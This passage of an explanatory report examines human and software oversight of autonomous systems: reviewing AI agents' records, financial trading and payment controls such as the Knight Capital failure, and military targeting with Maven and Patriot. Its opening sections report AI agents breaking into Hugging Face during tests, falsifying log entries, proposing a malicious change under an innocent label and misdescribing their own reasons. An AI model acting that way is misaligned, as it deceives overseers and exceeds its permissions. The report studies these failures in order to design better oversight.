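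OpenAI thinks software would have done better. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running on these tests, but it says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI reached both conclusions after the incident, when it knew what to look for, but they are at least plausible because software can read 70,000 messages as they arrive.

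This was an extreme case, but a milder version could arise whenever one company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent. The buyer's reviewer sees only her own agent's steps, so she can't review the rest of the plan however much time she has. Reid and colleagues warn that such interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can prevent.

### Summaries and explanations

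Reviewers with too much to read can use summaries. Three METR investigators did this during six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many as long as dozens of novels. They had AI agents read most of the records, and say they could not have done the work in that time otherwise.

The summaries were often unreliable. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. A third described how an agent had proposed a malicious change under an innocent-looking label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could and expect that other errors remain.

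A summary can also accurately describe a false record. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified some entries to show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they are still a good reason to keep the record where the agent can't alter it.

Smaller jobs have the same problem. Human checkers in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) compared an automatic evaluator's reports with screenshots of the agent's work, because the reports might describe actions that had never happened. In the browser study, a participant believed an agent's log that said it had put three items in a shopping basket, when it had put in only two.

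A summary's emphasis also affects how many errors reviewers find. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary of finished tasks. The participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably, so an orderly process can reassure a reviewer about a result she hasn't checked.

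Asking the agent to explain itself runs into the same difficulty, and the answer is less trustworthy because agents can misdescribe their own behaviour. One of the developers in the interviews estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time but still sounded confident. If a planted instruction has diverted the agent, that same agent writes the explanation. Anthropic withholds explanations from its automated checker for a similar reason.

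Training could make explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to write smoothly. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop, not one they have observed. They suggest having the reviewer record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. This would limit the explanation's influence, but she can form a view only if she has the facts from another source.

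### Judging the outcome instead of the steps

If single steps mean little, people could ignore them and judge the result. Many of the interviewed developers already do this with tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for writing good tests, they could skip reading the code entirely.

The argument holds only if the tests cover everything that matters, and the supplied tests in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did not. A good result can also hide an unacceptable method. The consultant in the salary example might receive correct totals from a folder in which anyone with the link can also read the salaries. A reviewer who judges the outcome therefore has to look at everything the agent changed, including things nobody asked it to change. Judging the outcome afterwards is too late for disclosures and other irreversible effects.

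A better version is to judge the combined outcome before it takes effect. The system in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* attempts this by tracking where each file came from. Whenever the agent writes a new file, software outside the agent's control records every file it had read to produce it, along with those files' own sources:

sources(new file) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ … ∪ sources(input *k*).

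The new file inherits the sources of all its inputs, even if the agent used only part of them. When the agent proposes to send a file, the software determines what the recipient would get and compares that with the user's instructions. The software then returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". The tested version blocks both violations and unknowns.

The software detected 89.2% of 120 violations in the researchers' tests. For one agent, using it as a gate cut the share of runs with unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. These were constructed tasks with clear instructions, such as "summary totals only". The method has less information to use when the user's wishes are vague, and it can't trace effects it doesn't observe. Violations that ran through several linked steps also remained difficult for people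 to catch. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with the log and seven of 30 with the statement of consequences.

The salary example is simpler. The agent could prepare the copy, the folder and the link in a private area, then ask once before anything became visible outside: "The consultant, and anyone else with this link, will be able to read 400 individual salaries." The reviewer could refuse that without remembering the earlier steps. The agent would still need separate permission to delete the log, and the simplest safeguard against that is to block it from deleting logs.

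## Finance: trading, payments and bank agents

Financial firms had to supervise software that acts by itself long before AI agents existed, and their methods depend on how quickly each action must happen. In trading, orders leave faster than anyone can read them, so people approve the program and its limits, and software checks each order. A company's payments can usually wait an hour or a day, so one employee enters a payment and another approves it. Agents that work for banks do both fast and slow tasks. Under a proposal published in Singapore in July 2026, software would check each of these agents' actions and refer some to a person.

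### The US Market Access Rule

Investors reach a stock exchange through a broker, and a fault in the broker's software can disturb the whole market. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, therefore adopted the Market Access Rule, also known as Rule 15c3-5. Under its text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), brokers need controls that reject two kinds of order before they reach the market:

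- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that look like mistakes, because the price or size is outside a set range or the order seems to be a duplicate.

If a broker limits a customer to $10 million of shares and the customer already holds $9.8 million, the software has to reject an order for another $300,000, even though the order is small and may be sensible.

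The broker must control these financial limits itself and can't delegate them to the customer. Its surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule doesn't require anyone to approve individual orders. It also treats orders from people and software alike, so an AI agent's orders must stay within the same limits.

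### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

On 27 July, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that ran its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and it had never retested the function. Once switched on, Power Peg would send orders without stopping.

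At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began e-mailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Other investors were also affected, as prices moved by over 10% in 37 stocks while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in them.

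Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in about a second.

Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

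Approving each action would not have been practical here. At 30 seconds each, four million approvals would have taken one person about 33,000 hours. A reviewer could have checked the 212 customer orders in under two hours, but they were genuine, so she would have been right to approve them. The SEC concluded that a second person could have prevented the failure by checking the installation, which covered eight servers.

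An automatic check on the router's output could also have contained it. Knight tested orders before they reached the router, but had too few controls on what came out. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it. There were on average about 19,000 trades for each customer order, so even a crude comparison would have revealed the problem.

The Market Access Rule was already in force, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate that said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that it didn't certify the controls themselves. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error. People who approve a whole system have far more time than people who approve single orders, but they can still sign without examining the part that later fails.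 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### The EU's rules on trading algorithms

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets out in more detail what people must decide and what software must do. The United Kingdom kept a copy in its own law when EU law stopped applying there at the end of 2020.

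Before a firm uses a trading algorithm or substantially updates it, someone chosen by senior management has to authorise it. The firm also has to set limits in advance on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses.

Once the algorithm is running, software must block orders priced outside a set range or unusually large in value or volume, and must cap the number of messages sent to a venue. Another control counts how often a strategy has repeated itself and, after a set number of repeats, switches the system off until a designated employee turns it back on. That employee approves a long series of orders with one decision.

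The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the algorithm while it trades, and their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of a problem. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $12 million every five seconds. At that pace, they would grow by almost another $150 million if someone took a minute to respond to the alert. Monitoring at this speed is therefore useful mainly as a backup for the automatic limits.

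Firms also need "kill functionality", the regulation's term for the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue. This can't reverse completed trades, and it might not have helped Knight much unless someone had also stopped the router from sending new orders. The regulation separately requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm. A stop button is especially useful in an emergency because staff can use it before they understand the fault.

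### When traders approve orders from an algorithm

In 2024, two years after a sudden crash in Nordic markets, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed firms' controls on orders. Most firms had them, but the controls varied widely and were not always robust. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore explains how the controls should work.

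ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. Suppose a firm sets a soft block at $4 million and a hard block at $5 million. If a trader enters an order for $4.5 million, the system warns her, and she can go ahead after a deliberate step, such as entering the order again. If the order is for $6 million, the system stops it. She shouldn't be able to override the hard block herself or get around it by sending two $3 million orders.

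The regulation lets a firm send a blocked order in exceptional cases, but the risk team must verify that trade and a designated person must authorise it. So algorithmic trading includes per-action approval, but only for the rare order that fails an automatic test. Unlike most people who approve an agent's commands, the reviewer also knows why the order has reached her.

ESMA considers trading algorithmic if an algorithm chooses the price, quantity or timing of an order, even when a trader authorises every order before it goes out. Some firms work this way and may argue that they are therefore not engaged in algorithmic trading, but the trader's approval does not exempt them from the rules on limits and testing. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does give organisations a reason to add a person.

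The EU's trading rules don't mention AI specifically, but they still apply to AI-based trading. According to ESMA, such trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the Act's Article 14 on human oversight does not apply to it, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change, and suggests considering new tests after a model is retrained.

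This may be awkward for a firm whose agent runs on another company's language model. The firm stays fully responsible for algorithms it buys, so it needs to know when its supplier changes the model. ESMA also says a firm should be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent, and to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions.

### Dual control of payments

Most company payments are slow enough for people to approve them one at a time. Under dual control, one person enters a payment and another approves it. For example, if a clerk enters an $18,000 payment to a supplier, the bank's system holds it until a manager approves it under her own login. This protects the company against theft as well as mistakes, because a dishonest clerk would need an accomplice.

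The second person to check a payment adds little if she only rereads what the first person typed. She has to compare it with an independent source, such as the original invoice or the account details in an older contract. If the supplier's bank account has changed, she can call the supplier on a number the company already had.

When an agent takes over the clerk's job, the company still enters and approves each payment in separate steps, but only one human is involved. A sensible compromise is to let one person approve routine payments the agent has prepared, and require two people for a large payment or a new bank account.

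Dual control also requires that the agent's login cannot approve payments, add recipients or raise its own limit. If the manager later hands the approvals to her own agent, the payment passes through two logins without a person looking at it.

### Mandates for agents that buy things

Dual control is too slow and expensive for small purchases, such as a pair of shoes. For purchases by agents, the payments industry is turning to mandates, which set limits in advance on amount, purpose, place and time. An agent may act within those limits without asking again. A 2026 note by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) discusses mandates as one emerging safeguard, along with keeping the agent's decision separate from the system that carries out the payment. The agent can then be flexible about what to buy, but the payment goes through only if it meets fixed rules.

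A buyer can still approve a single purchase at checkout. Suppose she asks an agent to find running shoes, and it finds a pair for $120 plus $8 for delivery. Her phone shows the shop, size, address and total of $128, and she approves. Her approval covers only that purchase, so if the price rises to $135 before the agent pays, the payment should fail.

Sometimes she has to decide earlier. Suppose concert tickets go on sale at ten, when she will be in a meeting. She authorises the agent to buy up to two tickets for that concert from the official seller, at no more than $90 each including fees, before noon on Friday. A few seconds after ten, the agent buys two for $84 each. Nobody approved that specific purchase, but software could check it against every limit, and she could not have lost more than $180.

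The mandate doesn't protect her from a bad purchase within those limits. The agent could buy two seats behind a pillar without violating it, although she could have excluded seats the seller labels as restricted view.

A payment can also go wrong when the mandate itself is valid. IETF's *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the body that sets technical standards for the internet, gives several examples:

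- Someone resubmits a used instruction under a new reference number or through a second payment company, and the money goes out twice.
- An agent with authority to pay invoices uses it to pay salaries.
- One agent has approval, but a different one makes the payment.
- The money goes to an account whose approval has since been withdrawn.

In each case, an earlier check can be correct about what it tests, such as whether the mandate exists. The draft argues that the last system in the chain has to check whether this exact instruction may be settled now. That system also has to record the spending at the moment it pays. Otherwise, two copies of the ticket agent could each see $180 available and spend it.

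It is less clear who is responsible for such a purchase. The buyer's bank, the shop, a payment company and the agent's developer may all be involved. According to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), responsibility cannot be assigned meaningfully until it is clear which service and which company are regulated. Several participants also doubted that countries would agree on shared arrangements. A mandate makes it easier to tell whether the agent exceeded its limits, but it does not determine who pays if it did.

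### One transfer under Singapore's proposal

On 3 July 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). It developed the paper with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. The paper is a non-binding industry proposal. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it doesn't indicate what future rules will require.

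The proposal covers agents that act without a person reviewing each step. Fintech News Singapore reports that they might make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit. The proposal has four parts: a system that identifies each agent and what it may do, a collection of the rules that apply to that agent, an engine that checks each proposed action against those rules, and a log.

Suppose a bank's agent handles supplier payments for a wholesaler. It may send up to $50,000 at a time and $200,000 a day, and only to approved suppliers. The agent proposes to send $42,000 to a packaging company. Before any money moves, the first part confirms which agent is asking and that it has authority to make supplier payments. The engine then applies the rules. The payment is within the agent's limits and the supplier is approved, but the supplier's bank account was added yesterday. The bank requires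 a person to look at any first payment to a new account, so the transfer pauses.

The reviewer calls the supplier on the number in last year's contract, confirms the new account and approves the payment. The log of this decision should include the exact transfer, the agent's identity, the rules in force at the time, the reason for the pause, the reviewer's name and what she checked. Baker McKenzie says such records are meant to support review, accountability and repair when the outcome differs from what someone intended. JPMorganChase's *Securing agentic AI* adds that they should be complete and show any tampering.

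Small differences in the transfer could change the result:

| Proposed transfer | What the rules find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 to the supplier's usual account | Nothing unusual | Executes automatically |
| $12,000 to the usual account | Half as much again as usual | Goes ahead, flagged for review |
| $42,000 to an account added yesterday | First payment to a new account | Pauses for a person |

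If the bank can't recall a payment, the flag comes too late to get the money back. Flagging such a payment makes sense only if the wholesaler can afford to lose the amount, or if the flag helps someone spot a pattern before the next payment.

The white paper calls approval of each action "operationally impossible", as quoted in *Financial Services*, a page by Akka, a company that sells software for running agents. That is fair at high volumes, but companies already have people approve large transfers, and they can keep doing so when an agent prepares them. The phrase also comes from an industry group whose members would save money by reviewing less.

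The number of reviewers a bank needs depends on how many of the agent's actions are paused for review. If the agent makes 10,000 payments a day and 1% need a four-minute review, the bank needs two reviewers who spend 70% of their time on this work. If 5% need review, it needs six. McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up most of the variable cost of a bank's customer-service agent, so banks will be tempted to choose rules that pause very few actions.

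The engine can establish that an account is new, but not that an invoice is fake, unless another system has checked the invoice. It also protects only the payments that pass through it. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, observes that the white paper never uses the word "API", the term for a connection that lets one program call another. Boksic's employer sells API software, but the point is practical. If an agent can reach the payment system through a connection that bypasses the engine, the bank has repeated Knight's mistake of testing orders in one place and sending them from another.

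### Which actions can wait for a person

In finance, the effect of a delay matters as much as whether someone can undo the action.

| Action | Effect of an hour's delay | Can someone undo it? | Suitable supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from a fast trading algorithm | The price has moved and the order may be pointless | Only by trading back at the new price | People approve the algorithm and limits, and software tests each order |
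| Stopping a faulty algorithm | Losses may keep growing | Yes, by restarting it | Software stops it, or one person does |
| Small purchase within a mandate | The item may sell out | Often, by refund | The buyer sets limits in advance |
| Holding a suspicious payment | A thief may get the money | Yes, by releasing it | Software holds it, and a person reviews it |
| Routine supplier payment | Usually none before the due date | Often not | One person approves it, or software does within tight limits |
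| Large transfer to a new account | Usually little | Often not | Two people approve it |
| Report to a regulator | None if the deadline is days away | A correction is possible, but the error is on record | A person approves it |

Large transfers and official reports are therefore good candidates for human approval, because they are few, they can wait, and a mistake is expensive. Fraudsters often rely on urgency, so if someone insists that a large payment to a new account can't wait for a phone call, that is a reason to make the call.

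Fast trading orders can't wait for human approval, and neither can most actions that limit a loss. Requiring two people to approve every action, including stopping an algorithm, would have made Knight's losses worse. It is better to require approval for actions that put more money at risk and to let software, or any one authorised employee, act alone to reduce the amount at risk.

Stopping an algorithm can increase the risk, though. Suppose it has bought $50 million of shares and is about to sell futures contracts to protect the firm against a fall in prices. If someone stops it then, the firm is left with the shares and no protection. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and to have another way of managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. Those positions can still lose money, but they no longer grow by thousands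 of trades a minute, so a person has time to decide what to do with them.

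## Military: approving targets and the use of weapons

Armed forces use AI in two ways that need different kinds of approval. Targeting software finds possible targets and suggests how to attack them, but a person still has to order the strike. An officer can approve the software's suggestions one at a time, as a treasurer approves payments. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself once someone has switched it on, so the officer approves switching it on and the limits on where, when and at what it may fire, much as a trading firm approves an algorithm.

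Killing someone is the clearest example of an irreversible action, so the case for having a human decide on every action should be strongest here. But some weapons have only seconds to respond, and an officer who accepts every target the software suggests adds little beyond formal approval.

### One target through the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, combined 179 data sources, including satellite images and drone video.

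Suppose a drone films a missile launcher on the back of a lorry. Based on CSIS's description, the target would go through roughly these steps:

| Step | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Puts a yellow box around the lorry and labels it | Nothing yet |
| Validation | Shows the video alongside other data, such as radar | Whether the label is right |
| Selection | Shows friendly forces and civilians in the area | Whether to treat the launcher as a target |
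| Choice of weapon | Ranks the available options by time to strike, distance and fuel | Which one to use |
| Order | Passes on the order | Whether to strike |
| Assessment | Shows new images of the site | Whether the strike worked |

People make five decisions here, each on a different question. An analyst who confirms that the box contains a launcher hasn't decided that attacking it is lawful or wise. US forces also normally estimate the harm to civilians and take legal advice before a planned strike, and a fast interface helps only if they still have time for both.

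Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Using one system saves time and avoids copying errors. It may also leave fewer people who handle each target and could notice something odd.

Maven also includes large language models, which can answer an analyst's questions, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest what to do next. Their mistakes are harder to catch than a wrong label, because an analyst can check a label against the video but would have to read 200 intelligence reports to check a summary of them.

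### What a thousand targets a day proves

According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as it could have struck before Maven. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of 342 a day. The article also mentions 13,000 airstrikes, which may be a different count, since one target can take several strikes.

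If one officer had approved 1,000 targets in a day without a break, she would have had 86 seconds for each. But an army can divide the work among many people. With the earlier staffing formula, and reviewers who are busy 70% of the time, 1,000 targets a day would require:

| Time spent on each target | Reviewers needed on duty |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 |
| 4 minutes | 4 |
| 1 hour | 60 |
| 8 hours | 477 |

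Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000. With that many users, even eight hours of work per target would have been possible. Fewer people have the authority to order a strike, so the final decision is more of a bottleneck. If ten commanders had divided the first day's targets among themselves and worked around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target.

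Staff may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. They could approve a thousand fixed sites, such as bases and radar stations, in six months by approving only five or six a day. Advance preparation is less plausible for mobile launchers, or for targets that US forces found after the fighting started.

The rate therefore doesn't show whether anyone checked the targets carefully. To judge that, we would need to know how long people spent on each target, what they could see and how many they rejected. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the tools produced in the war, but it disclosed that peak daily use of Maven, measured in tokens, rose by 4,425%. This suggests that staff relied heavily on language models, but they may have used them to draft reports as well as to choose targets.

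### Whether speed costs rigour

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The best support for this comes from Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, who said that before such tools, people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and language models make it five times faster again, a fifty-fold gain in total. Suppose a target used to take 100 minutes of work, including three minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, a tenfold gain would leave people ten minutes per target for analysis. A fifty-fold gain would leave two minutes, less than the original three, so either the software would do some of the analysis or people would do less of it.

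In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war. It needed about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, so each target received roughly a hundredth of the human time. If data collection took only 97% of the time, as Cukor said, saving time on it can't explain the whole reduction, although his percentages were probably a loose estimate and the two teams may not have done exactly the same jobs. Collecting data by hand can also be a form of checking, since someone who has to fetch an old photograph may notice its date.

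In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, though he had little idea why the machine had flagged them.

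This is one man's experience, and he was accepting possible targets, not ordering strikes. A high acceptance rate could also mean the suggestions were good, as it could with Claude Code's permission requests. It is more worrying that he couldn't see the reasons for the suggestions.

The Pentagon says a person always decides. Stanley told a conference that "you always have the human who will analyze the situation" and apply context and "legal intent", and that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. His statement and Manson's account can both be true, because a person can make every decision and still have little evidence to base it on. To catch a machine's mistakes, the person needs evidence independent of the machine's conclusion.

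Witnesses made a similar argument to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, on 16 September 2026. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and academic researchers, but nobody from the Pentagon. The testimony supports the concern but doesn't measure how US officers approve targets.

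### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a school next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base in the Iranian city of Minab. Breaking Defense reports that at least 175 people died, while Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that a US cruise missile killed 155 children and staff. The two figures may cover different groups of victims.

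Breaking Defense, citing other reports, attributes the strike to out-of-date intelligence. US forces were using Maven to plan strikes that day, so the target may well have passed through it. But public reporting hasn't established whether AI suggested the school as a target, whether a language model summarised the intelligence about it, or how long anyone looked at the target before the strike.

AI may have played a role even if the intelligence was old. If a database lists a school as a military building, software can quickly repeat the mistake and show it on the same screen as fresh data. But planners working by hand have made the same mistake, so old intelligence doesn't prove that AI made things worse. Software might even have helped if someone had used it to compare the old record with recent images.

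The strike also complicates the argument that preparing targets in advance leaves time for care. A planner may spend eight hours on a target and reach a conclusion that is correct that day but wrong a few years later. As with the make-up quiz, a person or software should therefore recheck the building's current use shortly before any strike, and the approval should lapse if neither can.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

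The best-known claim about hasty approval comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news outlet, cited in The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, as many as 37,000 at one stage. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

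The investigation also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 95 of those 100 are men. An officer who only confirms that each target is male can stop at most five of the errors, however alert he is. More time would help only if he also checked something more informative, such as the evidence connecting the person to an armed group.

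At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. This doesn't prove anyone checked them all, because not everyone on the list became the target of a strike and other officers may have worked differently.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch says it has documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, some of them based on AI. This partly corroborates the claims about Israel's use of such systems, but the 20-second figure still depends on an anonymous officer's account, and nobody outside the military can check how typical it was.

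### Experiments on advice about killing

Few experiments test how people respond to a machine's advice about lethal force. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues tested 558 people in two simulations of drone warfare. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial images, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say whether it was enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

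The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with participants, they still changed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their answers were right about 70% of the time before the advice and about 50% of the time after it, according to the University of California, Merced, where Holbrook works. They would therefore have done better without the robot, even though they had formed their own view first, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

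The participants were not soldiers, and they had to remember images they had seen for less than a second, which gave them good reason to doubt their own answers and take advice. An analyst who can replay a video may be more willing to disagree. The experiment does show that the thought of killing civilians didn't always stop people from following bad advice, even after the researchers had shown them pictures of what a strike can do.

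Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them trust AI more than they should. Because the participants were members of the public, an army would need to test its own staff with planted errors to find out.

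### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify incoming missiles and fire at them, either automatically or when an operator chooses to. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. An operator chose to fire in one case, but by one account the system fired in the other without anyone deciding to.

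In March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. Its software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British inquiry, the criteria for that class were too broad, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The operators believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

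On 2 April, another battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes what followed in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, crews had been keeping their launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire by itself. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready". But the battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired, and its missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The officer had approved a change of status without realising that it would launch the missiles. A commander needs to know exactly what an order will do, just as a reviewer does when an agent asks to run a command.

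American Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft in that war, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked for the US Army. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, found in 2005 that the operators had been trained to trust the software, and recommended giving them more control. It also noted that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen.

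It is hard to give operators more control when a real missile is approaching, because the people they are defending may die if they hold fire. Operators usually have more time to decide about an aircraft, so a sensible compromise is to let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require a human decision for anything that could be a plane. This may not be enough, because in both shootdowns the software had either mistaken a plane for a missile or shown a missile where there was none. Operators would also need a second source of information, such as another radar, that doesn't share the first one's error.

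### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

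The US government has explained that the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the directive depend on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment can concern how, when, where and why forces use a weapon. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each attack. For example, if a commander sends a drone to attack enemy radars in a given area for one hour, the drone may carry out several attacks based on her one decision, and this could still comply with the directive.

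The directive relies mainly on testing, training and review before a weapon is used. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces use them. Some weapons are exempt from this approval, including human-supervised ones that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or numerous to handle by hand. This exemption covers systems like the Patriot, which leave the least time for human judgment.

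The directive is about weapons, so it offers little guidance on software that recommends targets to people. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the title of Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

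The executive branch also wants to change the policy, but with more emphasis on speed. The Russian news site Life.ru reports in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* that the Pentagon, in its new targeting doctrine of April 2026, foresees a shift from people in the loop to people on the loop, where AI starts an action and a person watches. The stated reasons are the pace of future fighting and rivals' progress in AI. Life.ru also reports that a Pentagon official gave assurances that current technology doesn't select and attack targets by itself and that commanders control every decision. Taken literally, that can't include air defences like the Patriot, which have been able to fire automatically for decades.

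The Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. In May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst questioned whether Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, was designed for that pace. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, replied that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. One of his examples was an interceptor in space that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. A person might have time to authorise one such shot, but probably not dozens at once.

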